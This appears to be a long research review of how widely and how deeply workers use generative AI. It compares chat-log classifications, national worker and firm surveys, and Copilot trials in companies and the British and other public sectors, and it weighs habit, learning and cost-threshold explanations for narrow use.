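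A randomised trial could distinguish between these explanations. A company could teach a randomly chosen half of its staff to use ChatGPT for three more types of task, then compare how long each half takes to do its work. The report's figures show only that varied use and reported savings go together, not that varied use causes the savings.

### The purpose that classifiers cannot see

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers directly about which of their tasks they use generative AI for, which provides a check on the logs. They compared the results with chat log data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. It would be higher if all four measured the same thing well, because tasks that ranked high in one would usually rank high in the others.

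Use also looked much more concentrated in the chat logs than in the survey. The ten most common tasks accounted for between 46 and 61 percent of use in the logs, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

Bick and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because classifiers usually lack information about the user's occupation. An O\*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. Suppose a lawyer, a scientist and Ruth each paste in a paragraph and ask for a clearer version. In a survey, they might report using AI for a contract, a research paper and a grant application. A classifier given only the three paragraphs may label them all as editing. The survey would then show three tasks and the chat logs one, for the same three requests.

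More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers have an occupation that includes that task in O\*NET. For most people, editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report. Gathering information and designing computer systems seem to be similar catch-all categories.

Some of the apparent narrowness of AI use therefore comes from the method. It is hard to say how much, because the survey probably understates how much of people's use goes to a few favourite tasks. It records which tasks people regularly use AI for, but gives no extra weight to the ones they use it for most. If Ruth edits 50 paragraphs a week with AI and checks one budget, each task counts once in the survey, while editing makes up 98 percent of her requests in a log.

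Missing information about users' purposes can't fully explain the low correlations, because the chat data sets also disagree with one another even though their classifiers all lack much the same information. Differences between the products and their users probably matter too. For example, *Working with AI* found much less focus on computing and mathematics in Copilot than in Claude.

The logs are more reliable about basic activities. A classifier can label Ruth's request as help with writing without any information about her job at a charity. Writing also ranked first when Bick and colleagues asked about broad activities in earlier surveys, as it does in the ChatGPT data for work. It is therefore fairly certain that people use AI a great deal for writing, but much less certain that they use it for only a few parts of their jobs.

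### People and products outside the logs

A log contains nothing about people who don't use the product. If four people in an office of ten use Copilot, the log can show what those four do, but the other six could be avoiding AI completely or using a different tool. Even a company's own records may not be enough to measure adoption. Chatterji and colleagues could see how many active ChatGPT users were in finance or marketing, but not how many people worked in those departments, so they could not calculate each department's adoption rate.

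Someone who uses several products can also look like a narrow user in each. If Ruth looks things up with Google, edits in Copilot and plans a budget with a personal ChatGPT account, each company sees only one of her three uses. Counts and colleagues noticed that the share of programming requests in M365 Copilot Chat had fallen, and suggested that developers might be moving to specialised coding tools. If so, developers could be using AI for more of their programming even as programming's share of Microsoft's chat data falls.

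## What surveys show about how much of their work people use AI for

Unlike chat logs, surveys reach people who don't use AI and can cover every product a person uses. But they rely on people's memories and on how people understand the questions. The most detailed survey, by Bick and colleagues, produced the first nationally representative figures on which work tasks Americans use generative AI for.

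### Ten tasks for every occupation

Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four waves, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. Nearly 14,000 of them had jobs. These workers typed in their occupation, and the survey listed ten tasks for it, chosen using O\*NET's importance ratings. On average, workers ticked 4.7 of the ten as part of their job. Those who use generative AI at work then marked the ones they regularly use it for.

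This method misses any use of AI outside the ten listed tasks and any AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions in an email program, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

The respondents are paid members of an online survey panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match official statistics on age, education, occupation and other characteristics. Their estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to one from a survey that chose addresses at random and included people without internet access.

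### Many occupations, few near-universal uses

Bick and colleagues found that by May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least 20 percent of workers used it. The share of workers using it exceeded 70 percent in only about one in six occupations, including information security analysts (85 percent) and chief executives (80 percent).

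Rates of AI use are lower for individual tasks. They exceed 20 percent for about two in five tasks, 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and 70 percent for none. The highest rate, 61 percent, is for reading documents to gather technical information, followed by preparing research reports. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients.

Although 81 percent of computer programmers use AI, no more than 70 percent use it for any one task. This can happen when programmers use AI for different tasks. Suppose ten programmers all do the same five tasks, and eight of them use AI for three tasks each, with their choices spread evenly. That makes 24 uses out of a possible 50, so 80 percent of the programmers use AI, but on average only 48 percent use it for any given task.

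The rates for tasks would be almost the same if only five of the ten programmers used AI but used it for nearly everything. A moderate rate for a task could therefore come from many people who each use AI for a few tasks, or from a few people who use it for most of their tasks. Researchers have to look at individual workers to tell these cases apart.

### Differences between people who do the same task

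Bick and colleagues measured how much different factors explain the variation in whether workers use AI for a task. The task alone explained about 11 percent of the variation. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13 percent. The task and the worker's identity together explained 44 percent.

For example, an office might have four people who all do the same four tasks. If two of them use AI for every task and the other two never use it, each task has an adoption rate of 50 percent. Knowing the person is then enough to predict AI use perfectly, while knowing the task doesn't help. If all four people instead use AI for drafting and summarising but not for budgets or phone calls, AI use depends entirely on the task. The real workforce is somewhere in between, but closer to the first case.

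This result counts against the idea that people keep to a few uses only because AI is bad at everything else. If that were the whole explanation, most people would limit their use to the same tasks. But tasks with the same label can involve different work. One person's research report may contain only public information, while another's contains medical records that her employer doesn't allow her to upload.

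The 44 percent figure is also limited evidence of how broadly people use AI, because it includes people who don't use it at work at all. A non-user gives the same answer for every task, so knowing who she is predicts her answers perfectly. Much of the difference between individuals could therefore be between users and non-users, rather than between people who use AI for few tasks and people who use it for many.

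The task and the person together explain less than half the variation. Some of the rest probably comes from people who use AI for an unusual mix of tasks, as the residual cost in Bick and colleagues' cost-threshold model would predict, and some may come from respondents ticking boxes carelessly.

### Whether experience leads to more uses

To test whether people add tasks as they learn, Bick and colleagues compared people who had started using generative AI at least six months earlier with more recent users. The experienced users used it for 0.43 more tasks on average, after controlling for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they did.

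People who are keen on technology may have started using AI earlier, so Bick and colleagues also looked at the other tasks in people's jobs. For example, two people might both write reports. One also analyses data and designs websites, tasks that more than half of workers use AI for. The other also inspects electrical equipment, which nobody reported using AI for. If skill with AI carries over between tasks, the first person should be more likely to use it for reports, even if she is no keener on technology.

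The results fit that prediction. Workers whose rate of AI use on their other tasks was 10 percentage points higher were 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for a given task. People whose work tasks were well suited to AI were also more likely to use it outside work.

These findings support learning over the simplest version of settling, in which people choose a few uses at the start and never add any. They are weaker evidence against the habit theories, which allow for a burst of exploration in the first few months. Someone who explored for three months and then stopped would still have more uses than someone who started last week. A comparison at six months can't show whether the number of uses keeps rising after that.

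The group of experienced users also excludes people who tried AI and gave up. If people who use AI for only a few tasks are more likely to quit, the remaining users will average more tasks even if none of them has added any.

The evidence from people's other tasks has a different weakness. People who like computers may choose jobs full of tasks that suit AI. Bick and colleagues allowed for this by comparing people within broad groups of occupations. When they compared people within detailed occupations, the effect fell from 5–7 points to about 1. The margin of error ran from roughly minus 5 to plus 8, so the result neither confirms the effect nor rules it out. They consider the estimate unreliable because people in the same detailed occupation do such similar tasks that there is little to compare.

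They also found that the average time work users spent with generative AI each week stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026, which fits less easily with growing use. Existing users' time may have held steady, or it may have risen while newcomers who used it only a little lowered the average. None of these comparisons followed the same people over time.

### Receptionists and construction equipment operators

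Bick and colleagues also checked their results against exposure scores that estimate which tasks an AI system could help people do at least twice as fast. They calculated the typical adoption rate for each level of exposure, then looked for occupations far above or below it.

| Occupation | Workers using AI (%) | Predicted from exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 | 54.0 |
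| Medical secretaries | 16.8 | 61.0 |
| Bank tellers | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1 | 61.0 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 | 52.4 |
| Special education teachers | 70.9 | 38.6 |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7 | 19.5 |

Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure scores suggest. Bick and colleagues think some of them may lack the technical skills or have little incentive to try it. Clerical work also tends to follow standard procedures and involve confidential records. Many of the workers who use AI more than predicted can decide for themselves how to do their jobs. For example, a head teacher can try a chatbot for lesson plans without the permission a bank teller might need to use one.

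Differences between tasks support the idea that the effort of checking AI's output affects whether people use it. Only 8 percent of people who check documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for that task, compared with a predicted 28 percent. AI is less attractive for this work because it makes mistakes that people would also have to catch.

AI can take over part of a job even when the worker reports little or no use of it. If a dental practice installs an AI system that answers the phone, its receptionist may truthfully say that she doesn't use AI, although the system now handles calls she used to take. Bick and colleagues' question would not measure this kind of replacement.

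Chance is most likely to have exaggerated the gap for the occupations furthest from their predictions. The comparison could include an occupation with as few as 20 respondents, and in a group that small each person accounts for five percentage points. The broader clerical pattern is more reliable because it appears in several occupations.

The best exposure scores explained about half of the variation in adoption rates across all occupations, but less than 9 percent of the variation in whether individual workers used AI.

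### Searching, writing and summarising in other surveys

Other surveys use shorter lists of general activities. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a March 2026 household survey that asked workers about 11 job tasks. Fifty-five percent of workers had used AI for at least one. The most common use was searching for information or technical help (37 percent of all workers), followed by writing (32 percent), generating ideas (32 percent), interpreting, translating or summarising (31 percent) and administrative tasks (27 percent).

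The order fits the claim that people mainly use AI to search, summarise and draft, but the typical user does more than one of these things. The five figures add up to 159 uses for every 100 workers. Only 55 of those workers had used AI, so they averaged 2.9 uses each, not counting the other six tasks on the list. A few people who used AI for many tasks could have raised this average.

The total of 55 percent is higher than Bick and colleagues' 45 percent partly because the Census Bureau counted more kinds of AI, including voice recognition, and included anyone who had ever used AI for a task. Thirty percent of these users had not used it in the past week, so about 39 percent of all workers had. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives a weekly figure of 35 percent from Bick and colleagues' November 2025 survey. The surveys' figures are much closer for use in a specific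 week than when people have to decide whether they count as users.

According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page where the polling company tracks AI at work, 16 percent of American employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32 percent used it at least a few times a week, and 53 percent used it at least a few times a year. About four in ten of that 53 percent therefore used it less than a few times a week.

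*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), another Gallup publication, shows that frequent users also do more kinds of work with AI. The most common uses overall were writing (51 percent of users) and search (49 percent). Among frequent users, 21 percent used AI to automate a process, compared with 8 percent of infrequent users, and the gap for help with coding was similar.

Kemp also found that 45 percent of people with one or two uses for AI said it had improved their productivity, compared with 90 percent of those with seven or more. He points out that this doesn't prove that adding uses raises productivity. The doubts about OpenAI's figures on varied use and time saved apply here too.

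### Firms that use AI for a few functions

Firms report narrower use than workers do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on extra questions about AI in the Census Bureau's business survey, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, most often in sales and marketing. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions. The survey listed 15, including finance, human resources and customer service, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

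Nearly 65 percent of firms reported that their workers used generative AI for only one to three types of task, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Writing or editing was by far the most common, at 85 percent, followed by searching for information (50 percent) and analysing documents (47 percent), according to a summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Every firm counts equally in these percentages, whatever its size, and Allen reports that about 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. A café with four staff has no research department, and its owner may do the marketing, accounts and hiring herself. If she uses AI for all three, the café is still classed as a narrow user in the survey, even though it may have few other office functions.

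The figures on workers' tasks also depend on how much the person filling in the form knows. If a firm's staff together use AI for only three types of task, no single employee can use it for more. Yet workers who answered for themselves in the household survey averaged about three uses, counting only the five most common. Both results could be right, because the lists of tasks differ and small firms have few staff, but managers may also not know about some of the ways their staff use AI. In late 2025, 10 or 11 percent of firms answered "do not know" when the Census Bureau asked whether they used AI, and others may have guessed.

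Allen suggests that the answer people feel they should give about AI use may have changed. Soon after ChatGPT's release, staff had a reason to hide their use because companies were worried about security. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to say that their companies use AI.

Changing the wording of a survey question can affect measured AI use more than a year of real growth does. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) shows that the reported share of firms using AI roughly doubled, from 10 to 20 percent, after the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025.

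Surveys can also produce very different adoption rates without contradicting each other. Allen compares three from late 2025, which found that 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at a firm that used AI. Suppose a town has nine firms with ten staff each and one firm with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it. Then 10 percent of firms use AI, 35 percent of workers use it, and 70 percent work for a firm that does.

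Only about one in ten of the businesses that the Census Bureau contacted for its AI questions responded. That was still about 117,000 businesses, so random sampling error is a minor problem. A bigger problem is that the businesses that responded may use AI differently from those that didn't, which a large sample cannot fix.

### Weak measures of depth

Most of these figures show how many tasks workers use AI for but not how much of each task AI does, since a worker would tick "preparing reports" whether AI checked the spelling or wrote the whole report.

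Time spent using AI is one possible proxy for how much of their work people use it for. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that more than two-thirds of them regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. This suggests light use, although executives may delegate the work that AI is best at. Hours can also mislead because deeper use may take less time. A worker might spend 40 minutes polishing a funding application with a chatbot, but only five minutes telling an agent to prepare a whole quarterly report.

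The time people save is a little more informative. In the household survey, the U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. Just over half said two hours or less, and 30 percent said three or more. Another 13 percent said AI had saved them no time or had made their work take longer. People are probably poor at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. Still, saving an hour or two a week looks more like getting help with parts of tasks than handing over a large share of a job.

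A few surveys ask directly whether AI has replaced employees' work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 66 percent of the firms using AI said that it only assisted with tasks. Using the same set of questions, Garcia Luna reports that AI had taken over tasks from employees at 10 percent of AI-using firms. Of those firms, 71 percent said it had taken over only a small number. These figures suggest that AI had taken over more than a small number of tasks at only about 3 percent of AI-using firms.

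Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) gives a higher figure from workers. The research organisation and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 American adults in March 2026. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, and used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 27 percent said it had replaced some of their existing tasks and 21 percent said they had started doing new tasks because of it. Most of those who had tasks replaced had not started new ones, and nearly half of those who had started new tasks had not had any replaced. Between 34 and 38 percent must therefore have reported at least one of the changes, and more than 60 percent reported neither.

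Epoch AI's example of a replaced task is using AI to summarise a document that the worker would otherwise have read. That may be only one step in preparing a report, so a "replaced" task can be much smaller than producing the whole report. The figures also leave out people who use AI at work but mostly for personal purposes, who are probably lighter users.

Gallup asked instead about changes to the organisation. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved productivity and efficiency. Only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup interprets the gap as a sign that AI speeds up existing work for most workers without changing it.

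Part of that gap comes from how Gallup counts the answers. The 65 percent combines people who called the effect "somewhat" and "extremely" positive, while the 14 percent includes only those who chose the strongest answer. Only 17 percent called the effect on productivity extremely positive, close to the 14 percent.

Gallup's interpretation may still be right. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they had spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. We would expect this if AI mostly helped with searching and writing and did not affect the rest of the job.

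### What workers would like to hand over

People may use AI narrowly because they don't want it to do more, or because they want more from it than they can get. Brachman, El-Ashry and colleagues (2025), in *Current and Future Use of Large Language Models for Knowledge Work*, asked staff at a large international technology company how they used these models and how they wanted to use them. They surveyed 216 people in summer 2023 and 107 in autumn 2024.

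In 2023, people who used language models for work mostly described creating drafts or code, finding information and improving existing text. They often treated the output as a starting point. Nobody described using a model for automation, defined as completing a task in software with little or no human effort. By 2024, search, learning about a topic and summarising were very common, and several people said they used AI for automation.

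The uses they wanted in future were quite different. In 2024, nearly 70 percent wanted to use AI for automation, more than for anything else. One person wanted it to handle expense reports, time reports and leave bookings, and another wanted it to send out reports on a schedule. The next most popular choices were checking whether work met a set of requirements and analysing data.

People at this company seem to have kept to modest uses partly because the tools couldn't do what they wanted. A chatbot without access to the expenses system can explain how to fill in a claim but can't submit one. The company had also restricted some language models over privacy concerns in 2023. Both obstacles could disappear without any change in workers' habits or opinions of AI.

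The study can't show how much current use grew. In 2023 people described their uses in their own words, while in 2024 they chose from a list, and people usually select more uses from a list than they would think to mention. Only 37 people in the second survey used language models for work. Staff at a technology company may also be unusually keen on automation.

Brachman and colleagues asked about an ideal future, in which AI would presumably fill in expense reports correctly. Real users have to decide whether to trust a system that sometimes makes mistakes, and some who chose "automation" for expense reports might go back to filling them in themselves after the first rejected claim.

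## What trials and follow-up studies show about use over time

Suppose Ruth has an AI system fill in her expense claim, and it makes a mistake that gets the claim rejected. She might go back to doing her claims by hand for good, or she might try the AI again the next month with better instructions. Researchers have to observe her more than once to find out which she does. Comparing long-standing users with new ones is a poor substitute, because keen people tend to start early and disappointed people stop.

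Experienced chatbot users can average more tasks than new users even if none of them has added any, because lighter users may have quit. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who start on the same day, 60 use the chatbot for two tasks each and 40 use it for five, an average of 3.2 tasks. If 30 of the lighter users quit over the next six months and nobody else changes anything, the remaining 70 average 3.7 tasks, about half a task more than a new group with the original mix. Bick and colleagues found a gap of about this size between experienced and recent users in their survey.

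A trial can avoid this problem if it gives the tool to randomly chosen people and keeps measuring everyone, including those who lose interest.

### Six months with an office assistant

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months and were free to ignore it. Microsoft, which employs most of the researchers, supplied records of what people did in its programs, such as opening an email or joining a meeting, but not of what they wrote.

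More than 90 percent of the people with a licence tried Copilot. Weekly use peaked at 55 percent when they first got access, then fell and held steady at around 37 percent in the last two months. This closely resembles the common story of early excitement followed by a plateau, although introductory training sessions at some firms probably raised the peak.

The 37 percent were probably not the same people every week. Only 1.6 percent of licence holders used Copilot in every week of the trial, and the median person used it in about ten of the 26 weeks (39 percent). Most people kept using Copilot, but not every week. In the weeks they didn't use it, some may have been on holiday or using ChatGPT, which the records did not cover.

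The clearest effect was on email. Before the trial, people spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on it. Access to Copilot reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours across everyone who received a licence, including those who never used it. People with a licence replied to about as many email threads as before, and about as quickly.

For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a larger saving of 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 gives 0.36, which implies that the licences turned about 36 in every 100 people into regular users. The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that only those people saved time. If occasional users also saved time, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours, so the 1.3-hour estimate is safer.

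The saving on email appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. This pattern fits people quickly settling into a way of using Copilot better than it fits slow learning, which should make savings start small and grow. However, fewer people were using Copilot by the end, so those who continued may have been saving more than they did at first.

The results for documents are weaker, partly because more than half of the participants did not use Word regularly. A document took an average of 187 hours, or nearly eight days, from creation to completion. The time was about five hours shorter with Copilot, a difference that could be due to chance. The only clear reduction was for documents that several people edited, which took 12 days on average and which regular Copilot users finished about three days sooner. Documents that people wrote alone took as long as before.

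This is surprising if we think of Copilot mainly as a drafting tool. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people may have been more comfortable using it to keep up with their colleagues' edits than to write text. Time spent in Word didn't fall, so documents may have sat untouched for less time. People also completed about the same number of documents as before.

### Why meetings stayed the same

People used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, where it can summarise a discussion and list follow-up tasks. Yet on average they spent as much time in meetings as before. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft's companion report on the trial, meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose.

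Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that teams use meetings for more work when the meetings get better. If a tool takes the notes, a team might cut its weekly meeting to half an hour, or it might start brainstorming there as well. The other is that people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so few teams had much reason to agree on new habits.

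Dillon and colleagues prefer the explanation that coordination is the obstacle, and the rest of their results fit it. The types of meetings people attended hardly changed, but people with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves. If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should also change more when more of a team has it. The study found no significant difference between people with many and few colleagues on Copilot, but this test was inconclusive because even in the half with more such colleagues, only 37 percent of close colleagues had it on average. Most people on such a team would still need ordinary minutes, so the team would probably keep writing them.

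Use also varied widely by employer. On average, people used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75 percent at the firm with the highest. A person's firm explained about 26 percent of the variation in use, compared with 12 percent for how much they had emailed, met and written before the trial. Industry explained less than either. Dillon and colleagues suspect that differences in training or management explain the gap between firms, but they could not measure them.

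The large differences between firms suggest that office workers have no single natural level of use. If habit or the nature of the work alone determined use, people with similar jobs would settle at similar levels wherever they worked.

### Three ways to count a civil servant's use

In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations received Copilot from October to December 2024. The experiment had no control group. The share of licence holders using Copilot reached 83 percent in October and then stayed at around 80 percent.

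The Government Digital Service counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, so this result may not contradict the fall in Dillon and colleagues' trial. Someone who tried it on 20 October and never again would still have counted as a user in mid-November, and someone who went from using it every morning to once a month would have counted throughout.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, published more detailed figures in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In an average week, 64 percent of its 1,000 licence holders used Copilot, but only 30 percent used it on an average working day. Each person took an average of 72 actions with Copilot over 63 working days, or just over one a day. An office could therefore truthfully report 80 percent adoption when fewer than a third of its staff used the tool on a given day.

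Weekly use at the department fell little in the first two months, from a peak of 68 percent in mid-October to 67 percent in the third week of November. Daily use reached 50 percent on 8 October, well above the average for the whole pilot, but one busy day early on is weak evidence that use later declined.

### What people used Copilot for in government

The department also asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November, recording each task they used Copilot for. The 300 usable diaries contained 1,424 uses. The table combines the department's categories into broader groups.

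| Type of use | Uses recorded | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising meetings, messages or research | 432 | 30 |
| Writing emails and drafting reports | 281 | 20 |
| Editing or checking text | 181 | 13 |
| Asking simple questions and finding information | 181 | 13 |
| Brainstorming, slides, data analysis, images, code and scheduling | 264 | 19 |
| Other | 85 | 6 |

About three-quarters of these uses were searching, summarising, drafting or editing. Summarising was the largest category, although it was a small one in Microsoft's chat logs. This is probably because the diaries, unlike the chat logs, included the Copilot features inside Teams and Outlook. Transcribing or summarising a meeting was the most common single use, with 234 entries.

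People were also less satisfied with some of the rarer uses. They were satisfied with Copilot in 54 percent of cases when they used it for slides and 57 percent when they used it for scheduling, compared with 80 percent across all uses. If people stop using Copilot for tasks that go badly, as the theory of expectations and satisfaction would suggest, these uses are the most likely to disappear.

The wider government trial shows a slight sign of such narrowing. Copilot use fell by 10 percent in Outlook and 5 percent in Word between its peak in each program and the end of the trial, while the overall share of people using Copilot stayed about the same. Some people seem to have stopped using it in one program but kept using it in another, most likely Teams, which was the most popular throughout. Copilot use in Excel and PowerPoint never rose above 24 percent of licence holders.

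*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) describes similar habits. The department gave Copilot to 3,549 office staff for six months and surveyed them in the fifth month. Most used it daily or weekly, mainly to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and search for internal information. Many described its writing as a useful starting point that a person still needed to edit.

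### Who answers the survey

Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions do not seem to have become disillusioned with Copilot. Half of the users surveyed remembered being extremely interested in getting a licence when they first heard about it, and 77 percent were extremely interested in keeping it. But they answered both questions at the same time, so their later experience could have affected their memory of their initial interest. More than half of the licence holders did not reply, and people who had lost interest had less reason to do so.

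The other trials show signs of the same problem. In the cross-government trial, only 2 percent of the people surveyed said they had never used Copilot, while about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers received about 70 percent of the licences but wrote 82 percent of the diaries, so people who received a licence without asking for one were less likely to report on it.

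This probably inflates the estimates of time saved. Users in the cross-government trial reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Work and Pensions compared users with colleagues who had no licence, allowing for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* also calls the estimate from a controlled trial at Britain's tax authority modest. Both estimates still rely on self-reports.

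The Department for Business and Trade made a different adjustment, counting the time people spent on tasks they would not otherwise have done as a loss. Some people used Copilot to make an image for a presentation, for example, and some threw the result away. Most uses still saved a little time, but generating images and scheduling took more time than they saved. The department found no evidence that the savings had made people more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement.

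Australia's Digital Transformation Agency acknowledged similar limits in its Copilot trial. Participants nominated themselves, and agencies introduced the tool unevenly. If some agencies start later, newcomers trying out its features can hide a decline in use among people who have had the tool for months.

A three-month trial may also be too short. Microsoft says that people can take up to 11 weeks to start building a habit of using AI, which would leave only the last two weeks for the habit to show. Microsoft sells the licences and benefits if customers wait before judging them, but the point is reasonable. Microsoft also reports that nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences after the trial. This is good evidence that managers saw some value in Copilot, but we can infer little from it about how many of their staff were still finding new uses for it.

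### Slow starters at a research organisation

A German survey covers a later period of use. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, studied staff at Fraunhofer, a large research organisation that gave 550 people Copilot in May 2024. The researchers compared 106 replies from November and December 2024 with 90 from March and April 2025. People rated statements about Copilot on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

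Scientists' average rating of Copilot's usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09. Administrative staff's average rating rose from 0.94 to 1.35, but each survey included only about 40 of them, so that rise could be due to chance. Scientists also found Copilot easier to use over time. Neither group's rating of its output quality changed significantly.

Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as learning. Administrative staff do a lot of routine writing, so they could see early where Copilot would help. Scientists needed longer to work out which parts of their jobs suited it. In the cost-threshold model, this would be a fall in worker cost.

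The average could also have risen because disappointed scientists stopped replying. Most people in the second survey had not taken part in the first, and fewer than one in five licence holders took part each time. Microsoft updated Copilot eight times between November and April, so users may also have been responding to a better product. The first survey came about six months after people received their licences, so it missed any early excitement.

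People rated Copilot highest for structured work with text and information, such as searching, analysis and writing. They were neutral about using it to make images and other media, and saw little use for it in networking. Most ratings rose slightly, but scientists came to find Copilot less useful for feedback on their work, though more useful overall. They may have relied on it more for some tasks and stopped using it for others. If so, the number of tasks they used it for could stay flat while they were still learning.

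### Danish pay records and new tasks

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for effects on people's jobs as a whole. They worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. The latest survey, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents from 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

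The researchers then compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and similar non-users. If pay rose by 6 percent for both groups after ChatGPT's release, for example, the estimated effect would be zero. The actual estimates were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent by December 2024. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

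These results could occur even if people used the tools a lot. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which would leave their hours unchanged however much they saved. Pay can also take time to change, although most of the workers negotiated theirs every year. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company revenue figures after 2022, so they could not check whether employers were benefiting instead.

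In their survey, about 8 percent of users in workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17 percent where employers promoted them. The new tasks included drafting, checking the quality of AI output, and writing rules for its use. Some of these tasks are a wider use of AI, but others exist only because colleagues are using it. If Ruth's manager asks her to review the charity's AI-written letters, she has a new task but hasn't handed any more of her own work to AI.

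Use also depended heavily on the employer, as in Dillon and colleagues' trial:

- Without any encouragement, tools or training from the employer, about 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7 percent used one daily.
- With all three, 93 percent had used one, 28 percent used one daily, and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day.

Encouragement may not have caused the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard did not assign tools or training to workplaces at random, and employers with keen staff may be more likely to provide them. Even in the most supportive workplaces, nearly three-quarters of workers did not use a chatbot every day.

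Some people may change how they use AI by changing jobs. Chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have moved to a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support and office work. Those who moved tended to go into better-paid occupations where chatbots were more relevant, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. They were too few to affect the average for all users. A trial inside one firm would miss them because they disappear from its records when they leave.

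### Experienced users of agents

Agents might follow a different course from chatbots, because they can do more for people who learn to direct them. Researchers at Harvard and at Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and an agent, analysed millions of interactions with AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agents redefine knowledge work through cognitive collaboration*, people often began with simple requests and later moved sharply towards productivity tasks and long-running research. More than half of all activity was cognitive work, such as scanning documents, summarising complex material and preparing an early analysis for the user to decide on.

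This is the opposite of starting with ambitious uses and settling into modest ones. But much of that cognitive work resembles the searching and summarising people do with chatbots, so the users may have moved to more serious subjects without handing over whole tasks.

Digital Watch also reports that people who used agents for structured or knowledge-heavy work were the most likely to keep using them. This alone could shift the overall mix of requests towards research, even if nobody changed what they used an agent for. The finding that users move towards research is therefore convincing only to the extent that it comes from changes within individual users' histories.

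### Freezing, sorting and growing

None of these studies counted the same person's tasks at the start and again much later, so they test the habit theories and the cost-threshold model only indirectly.

Trials and follow-up studies are most informative about how often people use a tool, which seems to settle within a few months. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, weekly use had levelled off by the fifth month, well below its peak. That supports the habit theories, but it is also compatible with the cost-threshold model, in which people try a new tool on many things, find out where it is worth the effort, and stop using it for the rest. The drop in Outlook and Word use in the government trial, and the Fraunhofer scientists' lower opinion of Copilot's feedback, look more like the result of this sorting than of a failure to explore.

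AI use seems most likely to keep growing after the first few months where its best uses are hard to spot, as for the Fraunhofer scientists, or where the employer encourages people to look for them, as in some Danish workplaces. People who mostly write emails and minutes may find their main uses in the first week and have little reason to look further. Ruth would probably fit this pattern for her correspondence, but not for her quarterly reports, where she has more to learn about what to give the AI and how to check its work.

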